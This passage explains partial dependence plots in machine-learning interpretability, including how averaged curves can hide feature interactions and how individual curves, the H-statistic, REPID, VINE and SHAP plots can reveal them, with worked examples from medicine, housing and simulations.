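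target(age) = a · ln(age) + b.

Training starts by fitting a and b to the raw data. The network then trains for 50 passes through the data with the target fixed, after which a and b are adjusted to fit the network's current curve. These two steps alternate. The modeller also chooses whether to compare the two curves at the ages in the training data or at evenly spaced ages over a wider range.

They tested an age curve on concrete, which gets stronger as it ages, using 1,030 samples with eight features. With only 25 or 50 training samples, networks with the logarithmic target predicted strength better than ordinary ones. With 100, the difference vanished because the ordinary network learned the shape from the data. In a harder test, the networks trained only on concrete up to 15 days old, then predicted the strength of 706 older samples. Ordinary networks did badly, and so did networks whose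 curves the method had compared with the target only at ages in the training data. Networks whose curves it had compared at evenly spaced ages did nearly as well as if their training data had included old concrete.

This success depends on the target. Claes and colleagues found that the method still worked with a somewhat wrong target, as long as it was reasonably close to the truth. Engineers have good grounds for expecting a logarithmic curve for concrete, but nobody has comparable grounds for saying how the risk of death should change at age 67. The method is also slow because every training step has to recompute the partial dependence curve.

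Unlike a monotonic constraint, the penalty applies only to the average curve. Half of the cases could respond to age far more strongly than the target and the other half far more weakly without the network incurring a penalty. Claes and colleagues suggest applying the same method to individual curves, but they have not yet tried it.

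## What happens to the curve when features interact?

Many different sets of curves have the same average, so a penalty on the average curve leaves the individual curves free to differ. For the same reason, someone reading a partial dependence plot, which shows only the average, has to guess at the individual curves. According to Friedman, the plot describes a feature's effect completely if the effect either adds to the contribution of the other features or multiplies it. In other models the plot can still be a useful summary if the feature's effect doesn't depend too strongly on the other features, though Friedman set no threshold for "too strongly".

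### Sums and products

The condition for sums is weaker than it may sound, because the model as a whole doesn't have to be additive. Only the feature of interest has to stand apart from the rest:

f = g(x) + h(other features).

The function h can contain any interactions among the other features. As in a fully additive model, averaging h over the reference data only adds a constant, so the curve has exactly the shape of g. If heart rate and blood pressure interact in a model, the age curve can still fully describe the effect of age, as long as age interacts with neither.

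For products, the model has the form

f = g(x) · h(other features), so PD(x) = g(x) · average of h.

The curve is now g multiplied by the average of h, which is the same number at every x. It keeps the shape of g but is taller or flatter, and it is upside down if that average is negative.

The invented model of smoking and age from earlier, 2 + 0.2 · max(age − 50, 0) · (1 + s), is a constant plus a product of this kind, so its curve had the right shape even though the slope was wrong for both smokers and non-smokers.

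In Friedman's garnet model, which predicts titanium content, the prediction hardly changes with zirconium when gallium is at its lowest, and hardly changes with gallium when zirconium is at its lowest. Roughly speaking, as either one increases, the prediction responds more strongly to the other. A single curve for zirconium would therefore exaggerate its effect in garnets with little gallium and understate it in garnets with a lot.

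In the multiplicative case, the curve is flat if the average of h is zero. The simplest example is the model x₁ · x₂ when x₂ has a mean of zero, because the curve for x₁ is x₁ times that mean. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) discusses this product and warns against interpreting single-feature effects "in a vacuum" when interactions are strong.

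Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, give an example with three independent features:

Y = x₁² · x₂ · (1 + x₃) + a little noise.

The mean of x₁² is 1, the mean of x₂ is −1 and the mean of 1 + x₃ is 0. To get the curve for one feature, keep its own factor and replace the other two with their means:

| Feature | Calculation | Partial dependence curve |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁² · (−1) · 0 | 0 everywhere |
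| x₂ | 1 · x₂ · 0 | 0 everywhere |
| x₃ | 1 · (−1) · (1 + x₃) | −(1 + x₃), a falling line |

All three features matter, but two of the curves are flat. The third is also misleading, because Y rises with x₃ whenever x₂ is positive, which is about a quarter of cases. More data would not help. Liu and Hiabu fitted several kinds of model to 100,000 samples, and the curve for x₁ was close to zero in all of them. The result depends on how the features are distributed. If the mean of x₃ were 0 instead of −1, the curve for x₁ would be a downward parabola, and if it were −2, an upward one.

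Their solution is a new type of model, Tensor Separation Learning, which they build in stages. Each stage is one product minus another, and each product has one factor per feature. Every factor must be positive, so within a single product, each feature's partial dependence curve is its factor times a positive constant, the average product of the other factors. Multiplying these curves together and rescaling by one number recovers the whole product exactly, including its interactions.

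The analyst has to plot the two products of a stage separately, because the ordinary partial dependence curve is their difference, and the two can still cancel out. In the three-feature example, the separate curves show a parabola for x₁ that the ordinary curve does not.

This guarantee applies only to models of this form. Among interpretable models, the method was the most accurate on 5 of 27 benchmark datasets and in the top three on 17. Different sets of factors can fit the same data equally well, so the curves may differ from one training run to the next.

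### When effects cancel

A product can cancel only if its other factor is positive for some cases and negative for others. In other words, the feature has to raise some predictions and lower others. Suppose a model predicts a risk, in percent, of

10 + 0.2 · (age − 60) in one group of patients, and
10 − 0.2 · (age − 60) in another.

Risk rises by 0.2 points per year of age in the first group and falls by 0.2 in the second. If a share q of the reference data belongs to the falling group, the slope of the partial dependence curve is

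0.2 · (1 − q) − 0.2 · q = 0.2 · (1 − 2q).

| Share in falling group (q) | Curve at 40 | Curve at 60 | Curve at 80 | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 14 | +0.2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 10 | 12 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 10 | 8 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 6 | −0.2 |

The model is the same in every row. At q = 0.5, the plot is a horizontal line, although each person's prediction changes by 8 points between ages 40 and 80. Two hospitals could run the same model on their own patients and publish age curves with opposite slopes without either making a mistake. In the smoking example, risk rose with age in both groups, so the mix of patients could change the steepness of the curve but not its direction.

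The slope of the partial dependence curve at any age is the average of the slopes of the individual curves at that age. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) describes the flat line that results when equal portions of the data have positive and negative relationships. The line can also be flat when the portions are unequal, because the sizes of the effects matter too. For example, the curve would be flat if risk rose by 0.3 points a year for 25 percent of patients and fell by 0.1 points a year for the other 75 percent.

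*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls this problem aggregation bias. *Do not explain without context* (2021) calls the estimate itself biased when the model contains interactions. That wording is confusing because the curve is the correct average for its reference data. A reader makes a mistake by applying it to a single person or to a population whose makeup differs from that data.

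Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, study how much of a model a set of one-feature curves can capture. They centre the partial dependence curve of every feature and add the curves up, as an analyst might when reading the plots together. They prove that when features are independent, this sum is the closest additive approximation to the model, measured by squared error, and whatever it misses is due to interactions. The result fails when features are correlated.

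In the two-group model, suppose age is independent of group and the mean age is 60. The curve for group is then flat, because the average prediction is 10 in both groups. The age curve accounts for (1 − 2q)² of the variance in the predictions, which is all of it at q = 0, a quarter at q = 0.25 and none at q = 0.5. At q = 0.5, the best additive summary is the constant 10, so no other set of one-feature curves could do better when added together.

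### How far the curve can move

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, study how much a curve can change when the model stays fixed and the reference data change. They start with a model that predicts 1 if two features have the same sign and 0 if not. For positive values of x₁, the height of its curve is the probability that x₂ is positive, and for negative values it is the probability that x₂ is negative. The curve for x₁ therefore depends only on how x₂ is distributed:

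- If x₂ is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the curve is flat at 0.5.
- If x₂ is spread evenly from −1 to 3, the curve steps up from 0.25 to 0.75 at zero.
- If x₂ is spread evenly from −3 to 1, the curve steps down from 0.75 to 0.25.

When the distribution of the other features shifts, the partial dependence curve of any model with bounded predictions can move by at most 2 · B · d at each point. Here B is the largest absolute value a prediction can take, and d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

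Suppose the model predicts a probability, so B is 1, and the only change is that one group's share of the patients grows by 10 percentage points. Then d is 0.1, and the bound on the curve's movement is 20 points. The curve can actually move by at most 10, because it moves by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' predictions, which can't exceed 100 points. A change this small therefore can't reverse a curve that climbs from 10 to 80 percent, though it could reverse one that climbs only from 8 to 12 percent.

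### A flat curve for an important feature

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, showed cancellation in a model trained on data. They simulated 1,000 cases from the formula

Y = 0.2 · X₁ − 5 · X₂ + 10 · X₂ · [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The multiplier of X₂ is therefore −5 in about half the cases and +5 in the rest. They fitted boosted trees that were deep enough to combine three features.

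Moving X₂ from −1 to 1 changes the expected outcome by 10, upwards in half the cases and downwards in the other half, so the partial dependence curve for X₂ is nearly flat. Goldstein and colleagues call it "plainly wrong" to conclude that X₂ is unrelated to the outcome Y, and a scatterplot of Y against X₂ shows that the two are related. The curve for X₃ is also close to flat, although X₃ determines whether increasing X₂ raises or lowers the outcome.

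Under the true formula, only X₁ has a sloping curve. X₁ changes the outcome by 0.4 over its whole range, which is less than half the standard deviation of the noise. An analyst who selected features from these curves could keep X₁ and discard the two features that matter most.

Even the slight slope that remains for X₂ could mislead, because it arises by chance. In a random sample of 1,000 cases, the share with X₃ ≥ 0 typically differs from one half by about 1.6 percentage points, which gives the curve for X₂ a slope of about 0.16, up or down. That is almost as steep as the true slope for X₁.

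Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a clinical trial that gave 156 people with depression either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They trained a model to predict each patient's depression score after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, as if the choice made no difference. But switching an individual patient's treatment changed the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction, a clinically important amount. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. With so few patients and so many features, the model may have exaggerated these differences, but a doctor who saw only the flat curve would have no reason to look for them.

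### Age and cancer in the pneumonia model

The additive model of pneumonia deaths by Caruana and colleagues includes a term for age and cancer together. Among patients with cancer, this term is highest for the youngest and declines with age, while among other patients it rises with age. They think the difference between childhood and adult cancers probably explains this, because an 18-year-old with cancer may have had it since childhood without being cured.

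The model adds this pair term to the general age term, so the pair term alone doesn't determine whether a cancer patient's risk falls with age. Up to age 50, the general term is flat, so their sum falls for cancer patients. From 50 to 86, the general term rises by 0.62 in log-odds. That offsets most or all of any further decline in the pair term, because the pair term's colour scale only runs from −0.2 to 0.5 and so it can't fall by more than about 0.7.

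As an invented example, suppose that between 18 and 86 the pair term falls by 0.6 for cancer patients and rises by 0.1 for everyone else. The total age effect is then 0.62 − 0.6 = 0.02 for cancer patients and 0.62 + 0.1 = 0.72 for the others. If one patient in ten has cancer, the partial dependence curve rises by 0.65. This is close to the age effect for most patients, but cancer patients get almost the same prediction at 86 as at 18. In a hospital where 60 percent of the patients have cancer, the same model's curve would rise by only 0.30, which is far from the age effect in either group.

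An analyst can see the interaction in a model that has an explicit term for the pair of features. If a random forest had learned the same pattern, its partial dependence plot for age would not show the interaction.

### Bends, bumps and straight lines

According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, partial dependence plots can mislead when a model contains strong interactions. Analysts can apply this warning only if they already know about the interactions, and they may be tempted to look for them in the shape of the curve.

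Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026) combined several standard classifiers to predict heart disease from 11 features of 918 patients, and drew a partial dependence curve for each feature, in *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*. In their age curve, risk rises, peaks in the middle of the range and then falls slightly. They write that this "bump" shows that the effect of age depends on other factors, and that bends, kinks and cliffs usually mean the same thing.

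A bump in a partial dependence curve doesn't mean that features interact. Friedman's age curve for income has a bump, but it comes from an additive model, which can't contain an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues fit another additive model to data from Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise. The partial dependence curve for X₁ is a parabola, and so is every individual curve.

As Goldstein and colleagues point out, a partial dependence plot alone cannot show whether a model is additive, meaning that its features don't interact. For any model, we can build a second one that looks up a person's age on the first model's partial dependence curve and returns the height as its prediction. The second model uses only age, so it has no interactions, yet its age curve is identical to the original's. For example, if half the people smoke, the invented smoking model has the same age curve as the model 2 + 0.3 · max(age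 − 50, 0), which doesn't use smoking.

An interaction can produce a bump. Suppose that in one group risk rises until age 60 and then stays level, while in another it is level until 60 and then falls. The average curve rises and then falls, although nobody's individual curve does both. The bump in the heart disease model may have arisen this way, or it may instead be present in every patient's curve or reflect a small number of older patients in the data. Nahar and colleagues also plot pairs of features, which can help to decide between these explanations.

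The opposite mistake is to treat a flat or straight curve as evidence that there is no interaction. Nahar and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that resting blood pressure matters only at the extremes, because their curve stays almost level until blood pressure is very high. Their conclusion is correct if the curves for individual patients are level too. But the average can be just as level if higher pressure raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others.

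A straight, sloping curve can also mislead. In the two-group model, the curve at q = 0.25 is a straight line that rises by 0.1 points a year, but it doesn't match the model's predictions for anyone. Goldstein and colleagues found a real case in a neural network that predicted tasters' scores from 11 chemical measurements, using data on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The partial dependence curve for pH rises in a nearly straight line, which suggests that less acidic wines taste better. But for many wines with little alcohol, the model's predictions fall as pH rises, and turn upwards only at pH values that no such wine in the data has.

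If the partial dependence curve isn't flat, the model must use the feature, because an average of flat individual curves would be flat. Similarly, if the curve falls between two ages, at least one person's prediction must fall. The decline at older ages in the heart disease plot therefore shows that the model lowers its prediction for some patients as age increases, but the decline could come from large decreases for a few patients or small ones for nearly all of them.

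## How can interactions hidden by the average be found?

An analyst can start by drawing the individual curves, one for each case, as well as their average. The partial dependence curve is calculated from these curves, so plotting them takes almost no extra computation. Goldstein and colleagues, who introduced this plot, also put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value for the feature.

If the feature interacts with no other, the model is g(x) + h(other features). The gap between two people's curves is then the difference in their values of h, which is the same at every x, so all the curves are parallel. If the curves are not parallel, the model contains an interaction, at least on the scale of the plot. The curves don't have to cross for this to be true. In the invented smoking model, the curves for smokers and non-smokers coincide until age 50 and then spread apart. If two people's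 curves cross, changing the feature changes which of them gets the higher prediction. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, where X₂ has a flat partial dependence curve, the individual curves for X₂ form a large X.

Such a plot is easy to read with a few dozen cases. With thousands, the lines cover each other, which Liu and Hiabu call the "spaghetti plot" problem. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the curves for their 5,000 wines. But sampling can miss small groups. A random sample of 50 curves has a 60 percent chance of including none from a group that makes up 1 percent of the cases.

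### Centring, slopes and colour

Individual curves usually start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore centre them by picking a reference value of the feature, usually its minimum or maximum, and subtracting each curve's height at that value from the whole curve. If the reference is the minimum, every curve starts at zero, and its height at the right-hand edge is the total change in that case's prediction.

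Goldstein and colleagues tried this on the Boston housing data, with a random forest that predicts the median house value of a district. The partial dependence curve for the age of the houses falls only slightly. But the centred curves for individual districts fan out from zero, some upwards and some downwards, until they differ by up to about 14 percent of the range of house values. Goldstein and colleagues then coloured each curve by the district's average number of rooms. The predicted value generally rises with the age of the houses in districts with more rooms than the median, and generally falls in the others.

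A third kind of plot shows the slope of each individual curve. Without interactions, all the slope curves fall on a single line. In the smoking model, the line would split at age 50 into one at 0.2 and one at 0.4. Goldstein and colleagues add a panel with the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the feature. If half the people in the smoking model smoke, the standard deviation would be 0 up to age 50 and 0.1 afterwards. In the Boston forest, the slopes are all close to zero until the age variable reaches about 60, and above that some are positive and others negative. A random forest's curves are step functions, whose slope is either zero or infinite, so the software smooths each curve before calculating its slope. The smoothing therefore affects how wide a region of interaction looks.

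The region where the slopes disagree also depends on which feature the analyst varies. In the simulation, an individual curve for X₃ is level except for a jump at zero, where the effect of X₂ reverses. The jump ranges from −10 to +10, depending on that case's X₂. The slopes in the fitted model therefore disagree only when X₃ is between about −0.025 and 0.025. When the analyst varies X₂ instead, the same interaction makes the slopes disagree across the feature's entire range.

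The depression trial shows how centring helps when a feature has two values. Each patient's curve is a line from their predicted score with therapy to their predicted score with the drug. In the uncentred plot, the lines cross so much that they are hard to tell apart. When they all start at zero, the changes of up to 3 points in either direction are easy to see. Together, these changes span almost 20 percent of the range of scores observed in the trial. Colouring the lines by marital status made the difference between married and unmarried patients visible.

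Individual curves show that a feature interacts with another feature but not which one, so the analyst still had to think of marital status, one of 37 candidates. Liu and Hiabu note that the curves also don't show whether the effects multiply or combine in some other way.

### Is the interaction in the data or only in the model?

Flexible models can also learn interactions from noise. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that differences between individual curves may come from overfitting or poor data rather than from differences between patients. This matters to anyone who wants to learn about depression, but not to someone who only wants to know how a given model behaves, because the model will make those predictions either way.

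Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test for this, modelled on a police lineup:

1. Fit a model in which the feature of interest can't interact with the others, and record its errors.
2. Make an artificial dataset by shuffling the signs of those errors and adding them back to the model's predictions. In this dataset, any interaction with the feature is an accident.
3. Train the original kind of model on the artificial data and draw its individual curves.
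4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real plot among them.
5. Ask a viewer which of the 20 plots looks different.

A viewer who has never seen the real plot has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it by guessing, so a correct choice is significant at the 5 percent level. Goldstein and colleagues judged the real plot clearly identifiable for treatment in the depression trial. For pH in the wine data, the real plot was among the most extreme, but a viewer could easily have confused it with an artificial one. They therefore concluded that the evidence for an interaction with pH was modest, even though the model's predicted scores differ by about 40 percent of their range as pH varies.

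The test doesn't measure an interaction's size, and with 20 plots, the chance of a false alarm can't be lower than 1 in 20. It also becomes unreliable if the analyst repeats it for many features. With 11 features and no real interactions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 43 percent if the tests are independent.

### Surfaces for two features

Once the analyst suspects a particular pair of features, partial dependence can show the two together. The recipe is the same, except that the analyst overwrites both features in every row before averaging the predictions. The result is a height for each combination, which software draws as a surface, a contour map or a grid of colours. In the smoking model there are only two features, so nothing remains to average over:

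| | Age 50 | Age 60 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Smokers | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The gap between the rows grows from 0 to 2 to 4 across the columns. If age and smoking did not interact, it would be the same in each column.

The same reading works for two continuous features. Friedman's surface for zirconium and gallium in the garnet model is almost level along two of its edges and slopes only away from them. Cuts parallel to one axis therefore differ in steepness, and a single-feature curve averages such cuts.

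To separate the interaction from the two features' own effects, Wettenstein and colleagues subtract both single-feature curves from the surface and add back the average prediction, which the subtraction has removed once too often. For the four people in the original example, the value at age 70 for smokers is

10 − 8 − 5.5 + 5 = 1.5.

Here 8 is the height of the age curve at 70, 5.5 is the average prediction with everyone set to smoker, and 5 is the average of the unaltered predictions. Being both 70 and a smoker adds 1.5 points to the prediction beyond the separate effects of age and smoking. In an additive model, this number is zero for every combination of age and smoking status.

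A surface needs many more predictions than a curve. A grid of 20 values for each feature has 400 combinations, and the model has to make a prediction for every case at each one. There may also be few real cases near the corners of the grid. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Inglis, Parnell and Hurley fitted boosted trees to the records of 858 patients to predict cervical cancer. In their surface for age and number of pregnancies, the predicted risk for patients with many pregnancies is low in the middle of the age range and higher among the youngest and oldest. But few patients were over 43, so the predictions at the older end rest on little data.

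### Measuring interactions with the H-statistic

Eleven features form 55 pairs, too many to inspect comfortably, and the 397 features of the card-fraud data form 78,606. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) proposed a number that tells the analyst which surfaces to look at. For features j and k, their H-statistic is

H² = Σ [PD(xⱼ, xₖ) − PD(xⱼ) − PD(xₖ)]² / Σ PD(xⱼ, xₖ)².

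The sums run over the cases in the data, and each PD has its mean subtracted first. The numerator measures how far the surface departs from the sum of the two curves, and the denominator measures how much the surface varies in total. H² is 0 if the two features do not interact and 1 if their joint effect is entirely interaction.

A second version tests one feature against all the others at once:

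H² = Σ [f(x) − PD(xⱼ) − PD(all other features)]² / Σ f(x)².

In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the true formula without noise is f = 0.2·X₁ + m·X₂, where m is +5 or −5 depending on X₃. A feature spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3. The calculation for X₂ is then:

- The curve for X₂ is 0 everywhere, because the two values of m cancel.
- The partial dependence on X₁ and X₃ together is 0.2·X₁, because X₂ averages zero.
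- What remains is m·X₂, with a mean square of 25/3, or 8.333.
- The mean square of f is 8.333 + 0.04/3, or 8.347.

The feature with the flat curve therefore has an H² of 8.333/8.347, or about 0.998, which is nearly the highest possible score. X₃ gets the same score and X₁ gets 0. The statistic also detects interactions that don't cancel completely. In the invented model where risk rises with age in one group and falls in another, if a quarter of the patients belong to the group whose risk falls, the partial dependence curve still slopes upwards, but H² for age and group is 0.75.

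In a fitted model, H² is rarely exactly zero, even if the features do not interact. Friedman and Popescu therefore fit an additive model, shuffle its errors to create new outcomes, train the full model on them and recalculate H. They do this ten times and compare the value from the original data with the average of the ten. The lineup works similarly, except that a viewer makes the comparison. They tested the method on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. It correctly found one interaction among three features and another between two, and none for the other features they examined.

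On the Boston housing data, Friedman and Popescu found strong evidence that the number of rooms interacts with air pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio. They found no such evidence for the age of the houses, but in Goldstein and colleagues' random forest, the effect of age changes direction with the number of rooms. Both groups used the same 506 districts but trained different kinds of model. Age and rooms may not interact in the housing market, or Friedman and Popescu's model may have missed an interaction that exists.

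One of their surfaces shows house values rising sharply in districts that are very close to employment centres and have very few residents of low status. The most important rule in the model adds about $10,100 under nearly the same conditions, but only five districts satisfy it, all in Beacon Hill and Back Bay. The interaction may be real, but the steep corner of the surface depends heavily on those five districts.

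### When the H-statistic misleads

H² is a proportion, so it can be large just because its denominator is small. If a model barely uses either feature, the surface is almost flat, and H² is one tiny number divided by another. Inglis and colleagues showed this with a random forest trained on 1,000 simulated cases, where five of the ten features were unrelated to the outcome. The H-statistic was high for the one real interaction, but it was also high among the irrelevant features.

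Inglis and colleagues recommend leaving out the denominator, averaging the numerator over the cases and taking the square root. This expresses the interaction in the units of the prediction, and it removed most of the false interactions. For X₂ in the Goldstein simulation, the result would be √8.333, or about 2.9 points.

The denominator can also put real interactions in the wrong order. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio tested this in *REPID* (2022) with a formula that contains four features, each with a coefficient of 1, and several products of them. The products x₁·x₂ and x₂·x₃ have the same coefficient, and H² is about 0.14 for both pairs. If the coefficient of x₁ alone drops to 0.1, H² for the first pair rises to 0.25. The interaction is the same, but it makes up a larger share of the total because x₁ has a smaller effect on its own. In a more complicated simulation, one feature had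 such a strong effect of its own that the H-statistic usually missed its interaction with another.

Correlation between features can make interactions look stronger or weaker than they are. When Inglis and colleagues gave two non-interacting features a correlation of about 0.92, even the version without a denominator showed a moderate interaction between them. When Herbinger and colleagues gave two interacting features a correlation of about 0.9, H² fell. Part of the problem arises in training. If the outcome follows a curve as one feature changes, a model can fit that curve with the feature alone or by combining it with a near-copy. Friedman and Popescu discourage such combinations by favoring splits on features that a tree has already used.

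There is also no agreed threshold for a strong interaction, and the calculation is slow. For each pair of features, the model has to predict every case at every case's combination of values, so the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of cases. Inglis and colleagues needed 79 seconds for a random forest with 17 features, using only 20 cases. A sample that small makes the estimates noisy. They advise checking a high score against the surface. In their cervical cancer model, age and a history of genital warts had a fairly high score, but the age curves for patients with and without that history stayed the same distance apart, which indicates no interaction.

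### Splitting the cases into regions

One way is to divide the cases into a few groups with similar individual curves and draw one partial dependence curve for each group. This shows what an interaction looks like, which a number can't, and is easier to read than a plot of every individual curve.

Britton's tool VINE, described in *VINE* (2019), clusters each feature's individual curves by their slopes. It then describes each cluster with the yes-or-no question that best separates its members from the rest, and merges clusters whose descriptions are nearly the same. On 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-hire scheme, the partial dependence curve for the time of day has peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE separated out weekends and holidays, when the predicted number of riders rises much more gradually, without the analyst having to suspect beforehand that working days were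 different.

Britton also checked the groups against the H-statistic on three datasets. The feature in a group's description was one of the three strongest interaction partners in 60 to 66 percent of cases, compared with 23 to 30 percent for features chosen at random. The H-statistic is an imperfect standard because it has errors of its own.

In another test, Britton tried to reproduce the model's predictions by adding up the heights of its curves, one per feature. VINE's group curves did better than partial dependence curves on all three datasets, and better than individual curves on two. Britton suspects that the individual curves, though more detailed, did worse there because they include unreliable predictions for unrealistic cases. Double counting may also contribute, because a product such as x₁·x₂ appears in full both in a person's curve for x₁ and in that person's curve for x₂.

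VINE forms the clusters first and looks for descriptions afterwards, so a cluster may have no good description. Herbinger and colleagues showed an example where it started with five clusters and merged them into three, two of which still contained curves of clearly different shapes. Their own method, REPID, considers only groups that have a description. It works like a decision tree:

1. Subtract from each individual curve its own mean, so that only the shape remains.
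2. At every grid value, add up the squared distances between the curves and their average. The total measures how much the shapes differ.
3. Try every possible split on every other feature, and calculate the total within each of the two resulting groups.
4. Keep the split that leaves the smallest sum, then repeat the process inside each group.

For example, predicted risk might rise by 0.2 points per year of age for two patients and fall by 0.2 for two others. At ages 40, 60 and 80, the centred curves are −4, 0, 4 for the first two and 4, 0, −4 for the others. The average is 0 at each age, and the squared distances from it add up to 4 · (16 + 0 + 16) = 128. Splitting the patients by the feature that determines the direction reduces this total to 0, because each curve then matches its own group's average. A split that puts one patient of each kind in each group leaves the total at 128.

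Because the method tracks how much each split removes, it also measures interactions. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on 500 simulated cases in which the slope of x₂ is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on x₃ and x₁. REPID first split on x₃, which removed 83.5 percent of the total, and then on x₁, which removed another 14 percent. The true formula gives shares of 80 and 20 percent, so REPID ranked the interactions correctly and got their sizes roughly right. It also ranked them correctly in the simulations with weak and correlated features, where the H-statistic had given misleading results.

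Herbinger and colleagues then used a random forest trained on 891 Titanic passengers to study how age affected the predicted chance of survival. The partial dependence curve falls until age 20 and is flat afterwards. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. For men in second and third class, the predicted chance drops steeply from birth until the age of 20 to 30. For women who paid a high fare or travelled in first or second class, it is high at every age and rises slightly until 30. For women with cheap third-class tickets, it falls with age. The splits removed 64 percent of the differences in shape between individual passengers' curves, so each regional curve still averages over curves that differ noticeably.

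REPID finds separate regions for each feature. An analyst interested in both age and fare would get two divisions of the passengers, which are awkward to use together. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method, GADGET, which looks for regions that suit several features at once. In a simulation where x₁ raises the outcome if x₃ is positive and lowers it otherwise, GADGET split a neural network's cases at x₃ = −0.003. That single split removed 99 percent of the differences in shape for all three features together.

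Searching many features for splits increases the risk of finding one by chance. The same paper describes a check for this, in which the analyst repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model and measures how much its individual curves differ. A feature counts as interacting only if its curves differ more in the real model than in most of the models trained on shuffled outcomes.

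More recent methods use the same measure of disagreement for other purposes. *GRANITE* (2026) treats VINE and REPID as special cases of the problem of finding regions where different explanations of a model agree. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the regions to build a new model that is additive within each one, so single-feature curves fully describe the model there. It also warns that the regions can be mislabeled. If age interacts with income, and education closely follows income, the split may fall on education. The regions would still be useful, but their description would name the wrong feature as the one that interacts with age.

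*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* proposes a simpler measure. The method calculates how much each individual curve varies, then takes the mean and variance of these amounts over all cases. A high variance indicates an interaction, but a low one does not rule it out, because the method ignores whether a curve rises or falls. In the Goldstein simulation, every curve for X₂ moves by 10, so the variance under the true formula is zero even though half the curves rise and half fall.

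### SHAP dependence plots

Many recent medical studies instead use a SHAP dependence plot, which comes from a method of explaining single predictions. A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction. The shares are calculated with a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. The plot has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis.

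The usual version of these values can be calculated from partial dependence. A feature's value is the sum of its own centred curve, half of each interaction with one other feature, a third of each interaction among three features, and so on. In the smoking example, the prediction for the 70-year-old smoker is 10, which is 5 above average. Age alone accounts for 8 − 5 = 3 points of this, smoking alone for 0.5, and the interaction for 1.5. Splitting the interaction equally gives age a value of 3.75 and smoking a value of 1.25.

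For a 70-year-old non-smoker, the interaction is −0.75, so age receives 3 − 0.375 = 2.625. The two dots have the same horizontal position but are 1.125 points apart vertically. In an additive model, all dots for people of the same age would coincide, so vertical spread in this version of the plot shows that the feature interacts with others, just as non-parallel individual curves do. Some software computes a different version that accounts for correlations between features. In that version, correlation can also spread the dots, even in an additive model.

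SHAP divides each interaction among the features involved, so the SHAP plot makes interactions look smaller than individual curves do. In the GADGET simulation, the regional partial dependence curves for x₁ have slopes of about +3 and −3, while the trends in the SHAP plot are half as steep. Both plots are correct, but a reader who takes a SHAP slope for the change in a person's prediction would underestimate that change by half. Interactions among more features produce even less spread in the SHAP plot.

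As with individual curves, the analyst has to colour the dots by a second feature to find the source of the spread. Karim, Kim and Jeong left this step out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (2026). They trained boosted trees on the vital signs of 51,598 intensive-care patients, and age was the second most influential feature. In their plot, the amount age adds to the predicted risk of death generally rises nonlinearly with age. They introduce the plot as a way to explore interactions, but it shows no second feature, so readers can't tell from it which vital signs change the effect of age.

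### Interactions among three features

A two-feature surface averages over the remaining features, so it can hide an interaction with a third feature, just as a single-feature curve can hide an interaction with a second. Suppose a model has three independent inputs, each on in half of the cases, and predicts 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. Every single-feature curve and two-feature surface is flat at 0.5, because whatever the plotted inputs are, the rest are equally likely to make the total odd or even.

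The individual curves show that the average hides an interaction, because half of them rise from 0 to 1 and half fall from 1 to 0. The H-statistic for one feature against all others is also 1. But colouring the curves by a second input leaves rising and falling curves in both colours, and REPID finds no first split that helps, so it stops before the second split that would separate them. Real interactions are seldom this perfectly balanced, but a method that looks for interacting inputs one at a time works only if each input makes some difference on its own.

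Friedman and Popescu extend the H-statistic to three features by subtracting what the three pairs and the single features explain. With 11 features there are 165 triples to check, and with 397 there are about 10 million. Models made of trees leave fewer combinations to check, because features can interact only if they all appear on one path from the top of a tree to a leaf. In 100 trees that are at most six splits deep, no more than about 400,000 combinations of features can qualify, out of 2³⁹⁷. Wettenstein and colleagues' algorithm calculates the nonzero interaction values among any number of features.

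## What if the feature is correlated with other features?

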